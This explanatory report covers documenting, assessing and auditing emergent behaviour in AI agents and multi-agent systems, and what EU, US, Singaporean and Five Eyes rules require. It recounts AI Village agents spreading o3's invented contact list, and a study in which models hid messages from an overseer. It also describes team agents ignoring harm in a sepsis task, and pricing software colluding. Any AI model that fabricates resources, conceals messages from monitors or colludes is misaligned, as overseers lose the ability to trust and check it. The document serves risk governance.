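# Documenting, assessing and auditing emergent behaviour in AI models and multi-agent systems

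## Emergent behaviour and systems of interacting agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect what each other knows or does. Researchers call unplanned behaviour "emergent" when a model has an ability that its developer never trained for, or when a group of agents does something that none of them does alone. Organisations that build or run these models and systems need to document this behaviour, assess its risks and keep evidence that an outsider can check.

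### The 93-person contact list

A small, well-documented case comes from AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest that began in April 2025. It gives models from several companies a computer each, along with email, a persistent memory and a shared group chat. In mid-2025, four agents had the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. All four agents then tried for four days to recover the contacts, while several humans repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the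 agents themselves and the helpdesk.

In its review of the year, AI Village put the time spent at more than eight hours per agent, or over thirty agent-hours in total.

An investigator who read the agents' logs one at a time could have missed how the error spread. The log of o3 would contain a false statement, an ordinary error for a model that had also invented a budget and a phone. Sonnet's would contain an instruction and a file created in response. Each of the other two logs would show an agent finding a plausible file name in a shared folder and then searching for hours. The investigator would have to compare the logs to see that the other agents had taken one agent's file as proof. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that the false belief spread from agent to agent through the shared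 file system, without any message. A transcript of the group chat alone could therefore have omitted the decisive step. The agents' stored memories then preserved the error, and AI Digest describes the list as a "collective hallucination" in its log for day 63. It is uncertain how the episode ended, since AI Village writes that the agents finally gave up, while Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in.

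The episode shows that a group can fail this way, but not how often groups of current models do. AI Village calls its results existence proofs and warns against generalising from them, since it ran one copy of each model with one accumulated memory. It also reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, has not shown o3's habit of inventing resources.

### Agents, links, handoffs and principals

The remaining terms are easier to define with an example. A hypothetical insurer uses four agents to process home-insurance claims. An intake agent reads what the customer sends and writes up the claim. A coverage agent checks the claim against the policy, an assessment agent estimates the loss, and a payment agent pays the claim or refers it to a member of staff.

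A link is any channel by which one agent affects another, including messages, shared files and shared tools. In the invented system, a shared claims folder links all four agents, even those that never message each other. A handoff is the point where one agent passes work or information to another, as when the intake agent sends its write-up to the coverage agent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The insurer is the principal for all four agents. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own context.

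An organisation can easily run a multi-agent system without noticing. If a customer uses a personal AI agent to file a claim, a fifth agent with a different principal has joined the invented insurer's system. Reid and colleagues warn that customer-facing systems can be misclassified in this way. As of mid-2026, they had not seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions, but agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

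### Two meanings of "emergent"

An emergent capability is an ability of one model that its developer did not specifically train for or predict. Some researchers use a narrower definition and call an ability emergent only if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Hidden messaging meets both definitions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could decode it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-2 could not do this. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%, although neither was explicitly trained to do it.

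Emergent multi-agent behaviour arises from interaction between agents and does not appear in any single agent alone. It need not be harmful. In one contest, AI Village told its agents to compete at playing games. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers reran the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it chose.

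Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour from accumulation, in which many agents do more of what each already does. They also discuss the stronger possibility that a group might acquire its own goals or capacity for action. As of February 2025, they knew of no such case among language-model agents that posed an obvious risk, and they called the discussion speculative.

The two meanings need separate documents because different parties hold the facts. A developer can test a model before release and describe its unplanned abilities in a model card, the standard document about a single model. It cannot say how four agents connected to an insurer's claims folder and payment tool will behave, because that depends on who connected what to what, and with which permissions. The organisation that made those connections has to document them. Hammond and colleagues therefore want records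 of interactions and dependencies to complement model cards. Existing proposals include the "ecosystem graph", which traces how datasets, models and uses depend on each other, and the "reward report", for agents that keep learning after deployment.

Some findings belong in both the model's documentation and the system's. If a model can hide messages in ordinary text, its documentation should include that ability, and the system's documentation should list which agents exchange text and who reads it.

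### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. Both were asked to build a program that decides, from a patient's record, whether to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or to discharge. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to sacrifice. The test set held 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if everyone else is discharged.

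In each team, one manager agent split the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. An operator therefore cannot forecast a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's results on a different task.

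Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked the assembled program less often, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. Developers train agents to keep to their assignments, which is often the safe course, so a reviewer might find little fault with any one agent's conduct. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with a written safety specification for the whole team, brought the results back to single-agent levels.

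The experiment forced a conflict between safety and cost, took the single agent's choice as the standard, and used one company's models. It is still stronger evidence than the contact list, because the researchers ran each arrangement about thirty times and changed only how the work was organised. *Worse Together* (2026) extends the comparison to agents that serve different users. In 77 scenarios with a contested resource, teams with one agent per user reached worse outcomes for the group than a single agent coordinating for everyone.

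Interaction also spreads ordinary mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a three-agent chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents, including the critic, corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

A failure in a multi-agent system can be hard to trace to a single cause. At the invented insurer, a customer writes that a storm damaged the roof on "3/4". The intake agent copies the date as written. The coverage agent reads it as 4 March, when the policy was in force. The customer meant 3 April, after the policy had lapsed. The assessment agent values the damage correctly, and the payment agent pays an approved claim. One could blame the coverage agent for guessing, the intake agent for not asking, or the designer who let agents pass dates as free text.

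Reid and colleagues give several reasons why such an inquiry can fail. The record may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to pick out even from a complete record. Better record-keeping helps with both problems. Sometimes no decisive step exists, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Investigators can then attribute the outcome only to the agents as a group, so the insurer should name the accountable people before anything goes wrong.

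In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) define an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that evaluators cannot observe by testing single models, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that reduces the safety, reliability or accountability of the whole system. The four-day search meets this definition, but o3's invention of the list does not, because a test of o3 alone could have revealed the habit. Bisconti and colleagues also argue more broadly that even perfect alignment of each model cannot prevent collective failure, but they had not yet tested this hypothesis.

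The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, says that none of the failures is entirely new, but that agents make them faster, larger and harder to catch. The study itself accepts that separation of duties and audit trails carry over from human organisations, but describes some failures as genuinely new: one flaw can repeat identically across every copy of an agent, and the threat of dismissal does not deter agents.

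### Who governs the agents

An organisation's options for dealing with these failures depend on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. A typical example is an internal IT help desk whose agents sort tickets, route them to teams and reset passwords. The invented insurer also fits this category as long as only its own four agents take part. It can inspect, change or stop any of them, so its main concern is whether they work well together.

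Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. Each organisation controls its own agents and depends on those rules for the rest. This already happens in open-source software, where contributors from different places use coding agents on one codebase, under a common licence and subject to the maintainers' review. The study compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and is routine because both work within an international framework.

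No one governs an open environment as a whole. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, have sent agents onto the public internet to check in for flights and deal with companies' customer-service systems, with no register of acceptable counterparties. An agent there may be unable to tell whom the other party represents, or whether that party is software or a person.

An organisation's deployment decisions determine its tier, regardless of how advanced its agents are. The hypothetical insurer would leave the first tier as soon as it accepted a claim from a customer's agent. If that customer had agreed to binding terms of use and could be relied on to keep them, the system would be federated. An unidentified agent arriving through the public website would put the system in the open tier.

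### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures differently, by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a common goal. One demonstration used two driving models, one trained on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. Each had learned a good rule and both aimed to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Versions of the same model without this training failed in 2 of 40.

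Conflict arises when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. The term covers more than open hostility. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models avoided collapse only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, but more capable agents still have an incentive to take more than their share.

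Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually at a third party's expense. After German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The software was much simpler than today's agents, and the collusion is inferred from prices. Still, the case suggests that programs can arrive at a collusive strategy without being instructed to collude.

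The contact list case does not fit this scheme well. The four agents shared a goal, which suggests miscoordination, but they coordinated successfully on a falsehood. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases by covering failures of competence and errors that spread through a network under risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves. An assessor who looked only for the three named types of failure could overlook cases like this one.

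### The order of the work

An organisation first establishes its duties, because these determine what it must document and for whom. It then documents the model, or obtains the developer's documentation and checks it for omissions. Using this documentation, it maps the agents, their links and their principals, and assesses how the agents could fail together. Testers use the assessment to decide which failures to provoke when they run the agents as one system.

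Once the system is in use, the organisation keeps an interaction record of what each agent did, sent, received or delegated, when, and on whose authority. It uses this record to investigate and report incidents, and later as evidence for a regulator or auditor. The organisation revisits the map whenever a new agent or link appears. The invented insurer, for example, would do so when a customer's own agent first files a claim.

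## What the rules require organisations to document

Few rules mention interaction between AI agents, and those that do differ in legal force and in whom they apply to. An organisation first has to establish which rules bind it and in what role, because the developer of a model, the builder of a system on that model and the company that uses the system must each produce different documents.

The EU's AI Act binds all of these companies, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers of the most advanced models. Official guidance carries no penalties of its own, though an authority or court may consult it when judging whether an organisation took reasonable care. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets one part of the AI Act. The *Model AI Governance Framework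 for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that want to deploy agents, and it reached version 1.5 in May. Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Reporting under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* is voluntary.

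| Source | Force | Addressed to | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law | Providers and deployers of systems | Description, risk analysis and monitoring, including interaction with other AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding law | Model developers | Technical documentation; risk assessment for the most capable models | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
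| SB 53 | Binding law | Developers of the most advanced models | Public safety framework and a report on each new model | Since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Binding law | Developers of the most advanced models | Similar to SB 53 | From 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission guidelines | Official guidance | Providers, deployers and authorities | Classification of linked agents as one system | Draft |
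| IMDA framework | Official guidance | Organisations deploying agents | Risk assessment that covers multi-agent risks | Version 1.5, May 2026 |
| Australian Signals Directorate paper | Official guidance | Organisations that build, deploy or run agents | Security assessment that covers links between agents | May 2026 |
| OECD framework | Voluntary reporting | Organisations that develop or use advanced AI | Answers about agent risks and controls | Version 2.0, May 2026 |

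### How the AI Act covers agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and is also an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, often with a different company responsible for each. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model or system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses a system professionally. If the hypothetical insurer builds its four claims agents on a licensed model, the model's developer is the provider of the model,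 and the insurer is both provider and deployer of the system. If the insurer buys the finished system from a vendor, the vendor is the system's provider and the insurer is only the deployer.

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an insurer that buys a general document-reading agent and uses it to price health policies would be changing the agent's purpose.

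Most of the Act's documentation duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. The only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

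The invented insurer's agents process home-insurance claims, so they fall outside the list. The insurer must still make sure customers know when they are dealing with an AI system, and data-protection law still applies. But the AI Act does not require it to describe how its agents affect one another, even though a misread date can lead to a wrongly paid claim.

A vendor cannot take an agent out of the high-risk class simply by adding a disclaimer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a vendor presents an agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service does not exclude a high-risk use if the vendor's examples or advertising promote it.

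### Several low-risk agents and one high-risk decision

Suppose the invented insurer starts selling health insurance and uses four agents to prepare quotes. An intake agent summarises the application. A records agent retrieves the applicant's medical history and assigns standard codes to it. A comparison agent finds earlier customers with similar histories and averages their costs. A drafting agent enters a price in a quote, which a human underwriter signs.

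Each agent's task seems minor. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or does preparatory work. The intake agent's vendor could call its task preparatory, and the drafting agent's vendor could call its task procedural. If all four agents were exempt on such grounds, they would together set the price of someone's health insurance, and nobody would have to produce the documents required for high-risk systems.

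The European Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. They explicitly include agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Components that would be exempt on their own lose that exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, said this effectively rules out artificially splitting a system to avoid the high-risk class.

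The underwriter's signature does not change the result either. In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, so it cannot by itself take the system out of the high-risk class. It can only be evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people. The comparison agent probably does this when it estimates a named applicant's health costs, so it might be high-risk even on its own.

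Some agents stay outside the combined system. The Commission would still exempt procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. An agent that posts the signed policy to the customer would probably qualify. The intake agent probably would not, because the other agents work from its summary. In the roof claim, an agent that only copied an ambiguous date still helped to determine whether the customer was paid. A provider that wants to call an agent preparatory should therefore record how a mistake by that agent would affect the final decision.

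The rule applies less clearly when nobody intended the link. Suppose the insurer's complaints agent saves notes in a folder that the comparison agent can also read, and customers who complain begin to receive higher quotes. The agents' joint outputs influence a decision, which suggests that they form one system. But the complaints agent has no high-risk purpose, and the Commission's sentence on agents requires the linked actions to serve such a purpose. The draft does not settle this case, although organisations are most likely to overlook this kind of interaction.

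It also does not fully settle who must document a system that combines several vendors' products. If the insurer chose and connected the products, it is the most likely provider of the combined system, since no vendor knows the whole system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between the companies involved.

The guidelines were still a draft as of early December 2026. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, consultation ran until 23 July, with adoption planned by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. An insurer can still use the draft to predict how national authorities will classify its system, but should keep a dated record of its reasoning in case the wording changes.

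### Purpose or autonomy

Under the one-system rule, the Act still classifies systems by what they are for. Some features of agents suggest classifying them by autonomy, meaning how freely they decide what to do.

An agent with more freedom is harder to predict, so IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that make a failure more likely. It contrasts an agent that follows a set procedure with one that uses its own judgement at every step. A provider declares a system's purpose before release, but an agent chooses its tools and steps while it runs, so its actions can go beyond that purpose. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars think this strains the Act's assumptions of discrete products, stable risks and fixed roles. A class based on autonomy could also cover systems that Annex III omits, such as the home-insurance agents, which can send money without asking anyone. The EU already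 considers autonomy when it classifies models. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates the model as having systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable general-purpose models.

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, and they oppose classifying agents by architecture. Most agents share the same basic design, so the design is little help in judging the harm they can do. An agent that ranks job applicants by a rigid script, for example, has almost no autonomy but can still prevent someone from getting a job.

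If classification were based on autonomy, a provider could also claim a lower class simply by adding a confirmation button, even if the employee who presses it approves everything. The draft guidelines rule this out.

A case study in Singapore's framework shows a further difficulty with classifying by autonomy. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. It used the scores to decide how much autonomy to give its agent. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. An engineer must approve its fixes for another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data. The remaining 10%, including security changes, are in the most serious tier. If Dayos had classified requests by autonomy instead, password resets would have been in the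 highest class, even though they are harmless enough for the agent to handle alone.

Rating each agent's autonomy would also miss risks that come from how work is divided among agents, as in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues.

Purpose is therefore the better test of who owes legal duties, because an authority can check it before release and it reflects who may be harmed. Autonomy belongs in the risk assessment, where Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider it. A test based on purpose leaves the home-insurance agents uncovered. The Act addresses such gaps by having the Commission review Annex III every year and allowing it to add uses, subject to conditions.

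On either view, the organisation needs much the same information at the start. Nannini and colleagues call for an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Without it, the hypothetical insurer could not establish the combined system's purpose or how freely each agent acts.

### What a high-risk file must contain

The provider of the invented health-pricing system would have to describe interaction in several documents.

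Annex IV sets the contents of the technical documentation, the main file that a provider prepares before release. The provider must describe how the system interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. It must also describe the system's architecture and explain how the software components feed into one another. Under the one-system rule, the link between the intake agent and the comparison agent belongs in the description of the architecture, while a link to a reinsurer's agent belongs in the description of outside interactions. Drawing the system's boundary more narrowly would move a link from the first description to the second, but the provider would still have to document it.

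Annex IV requires the provider to describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk. A known pattern of group behaviour would belong in that description, although the annex does not use the word "emergent". For the health-pricing system, the provider might write that the comparison agent accepts the records agent's medical codes without checking them, so one wrong code can raise a price with no further warning.

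Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment with what it learns after release. It has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

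"Reasonably foreseeable" is hard to apply to emergent behaviour. A provider can foresee that agents may accept one another's false statements, because researchers and governments have published descriptions of that failure, even though nobody could have predicted the details of AI Village's search for the contact list. Each published catalogue of multi-agent failures makes it harder for a provider to argue that it could not have known. The provider would be in a stronger position if its file listed the types of failure it considered, including those it dismissed, with reasons.

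Article 15 also requires organisations to design high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from interaction with people or other systems. The file therefore needs evidence of how the system behaves when another agent sends it faulty input.

Article 13 requires the instructions that a provider gives to deployers to cover known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may create risks. If a vendor knows that its comparison agent treats every file in a shared folder as verified, the instructions should include that fact, because the insurer decides who else can write to the folder.

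Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. Article 26 does not mention other AI systems, but an insurer that connects a fifth agent should check whether the instructions allow it. A connection that the provider did not plan for could amount to a substantial modification, and the insurer would then take on the provider's duties.

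Article 72(2) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release. Where relevant, this monitoring must include an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems. Providers usually cannot see which agents their customers have connected, but the Act allows them to obtain data from deployers or other sources. In practice, a provider would need a contract that requires customers, such as an insurer, to report new connections.

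Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including those that use AI to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the authority. They must also update the assessment if relevant elements change during use, and adding an agent that influences the price could well be such a change.

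Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agentic system cannot currently meet these requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Drift here means change during use, for example because an agent accumulates memories. A provider has to distinguish adaptation it planned for from a change large enough to count as a substantial modification, and it cannot do so without a record of the drift. This conclusion is a legal analysis, not a court ruling, but it follows closely from the Act's own concepts.

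### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including health-insurance pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which according to Mayer Brown (2026) became applicable on 27 July 2026.

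One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, with the others still in development. For now, a provider has no agreed format for describing how its agents interact and must be able to defend the format it chooses.

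According to the draft guidelines, Article 111 applies the high-risk rules to a system in use before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This description predates the July amendment, so an organisation should take the cut-off date from the Act's current text. It should also record the date of each change to its agents and links, since it may later have to show whether the design changed significantly.

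Model developers have less time, because the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it. For a model with systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk, including the risk from agentic use, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out how. According to Uuk, the Commission has already requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how the companies changed their risk assessments afterwards.

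### California and New York

The two American state laws concern what model developers must publish. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. In it they must explain how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce that risk, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect the model from theft. They must also cover risks from their internal use of a model, including the possibility that it circumvents oversight. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

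Developers also publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Large developers also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow.

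In SB 53, catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Most failures in business systems cause far less harm. The law does not require developers to describe how several agents interact, although a developer that runs many agents internally might have to discuss their interactions if these could contribute to such an incident.

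In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it along the lines of California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish information about how they manage severe risks, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. The amendments changed which developers the act covers and what they must do, so accounts of the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 can be misleading.

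Neither law applies to the invented insurer, because it develops no models of this size. It can still use the publications as evidence about the model its agents run on, including any unexpected capability the developer found, but not about how the agents interact.

### Guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies

For the home-insurance system, which falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, government guidance offers a more detailed starting point than the law does.

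Singapore's framework applies to organisations that build their own agents and to those that buy them. IMDA added a part on multi-agent risks in version 1.5, after feedback from more than 60 companies. This part covers the miscoordination, conflict and collusion that Hammond and colleagues describe, and adds agent sprawl, in which an organisation accumulates agents that nobody manages centrally. In its example of conflict, which would fit an insurer well, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.

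IMDA also warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several unpredictable agents work together, but says researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems pose different kinds of risk.

For the risk assessment, IMDA separates factors that make a failure worse from those that make it more likely. The first group includes access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse. The second includes autonomy, the difficulty of the task, exposure to outside systems and, since version 1.5, the complexity of the system. The invented claims system has factors from both groups, because it handles personal data and sends payments, and its agents hand work to one another. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through the system. The insurer would follow a customer's message from the intake agent to the decision to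 pay.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners treat the same systems as a security problem. They group risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In their example, a small flaw in how planning, retrieval and execution agents coordinate makes them repeatedly replan and hand off unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs that others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which compromises a second agent, and false information spreads because the agents trust one another.

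Documentation goes out of date when agents start to rely on each other in new ways. In another scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. A list of the permissions granted at launch would be accurate but would not reveal this danger. The organisation also needs to record which agents rely on which others, and to review permissions when that changes.

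The agencies do not present these illustrative scenarios as real incidents or estimate how often such failures occur. The scenarios describe plausible mechanisms, one of which resembles the search for the invented contact list, so an assessor can use them to check whether a system could fail in similar ways.

The agencies are stricter than IMDA about what agents should be used for. They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. IMDA has organisations weigh the risks of each use against its benefits and then limit what the agents can do. An insurer that followed the agencies' advice would probably not let an agent pay claims, while one that followed IMDA might allow small payments and require human approval for larger ones. If the insurer does let an agent pay claims,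 it should record which advice it departed from and why, since an auditor is likely to ask.

### What companies report voluntarily

Organisations' answers under the Hiroshima framework give some idea of how many already do this work. The framework monitors how developers of advanced AI use a code of conduct that came out of Japan's G7 presidency in 2023. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, partly to attract smaller companies. The new version includes direct questions about risks and controls specific to agents.

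Two OECD analysts summarised the answers in *Governing agentic AI*, a December 2026 OECD post that gives their own views. They count 31 organisations that reported, of which 26 build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 describe specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and 16 explain how they cover agents in risk management over a system's lifetime. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including its tools, data, memory, connections and workflows as well as the model. Being small does not seem to be a barrier, since one of the organisations that look beyond the model is a micro-enterprise that checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach.

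The drop from 20 to eight suggests that many organisations look for agent risks without examining how the parts of a system work together. Even the eight may not have studied interaction between agents, because an assessment can cover an agent's tools, memory and connected databases without covering what happens when a second agent writes to the same memory.

Self-reports are good evidence of what organisations know they should do and are willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of what they actually do. One company may describe a risk assessment that it carries out badly, and another may assess its whole system without mentioning it, so the true number could be higher or lower than eight. The 31 organisations also chose to take part. Companies that pay less attention to AI risk are probably less likely to volunteer, so the true proportions across industry could well be lower.

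Brookings studied the framework's first reporting cycle and found that the reporting format made submissions hard to compare. It recommended stronger verification of their contents. The direct questions in version 2.0 make comparison easier, but an answer does not prove that an assessment took place. A reader would need the assessment itself to confirm that, with its date, the version of the system it covered and the changes that followed.

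## Documenting a model's unexpected capabilities and tendencies

The developer's documentation of its model is usually the earliest record of emergent behaviour. It has to cover both what the model can do (its capabilities) and what it is inclined to do when it has a choice (its tendencies). Developers cannot test for everything, and how well they can prepare depends partly on whether new abilities appear without warning or build up gradually.

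### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance but larger ones did much better. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

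*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger models came from the scoring. Over 92% of the reported cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, relied on one of two scores that give no credit for a near miss. When the researchers instead counted how many changes would correct a wrong arithmetic answer, GPT-3 improved smoothly with size. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsher score.

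Suppose the hypothetical insurer takes ten steps to settle a claim, any wrong step spoils the claim, and mistakes are independent. The chance of settling a claim correctly is then the success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate per step | Claims with all ten steps correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

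When a model's accuracy per step improves from 80% to 95%, its share of correct claims rises from 11% to 60%. A manager who tracked only finished claims would see a series of useless models and then, with little warning, a useful one.

Real agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent that gets 80% of steps right repaired half its errors, it would get 90% right and finish 35% of claims instead of 11%. A new checking tool can therefore cause a jump in the completion rate without any change to the model.

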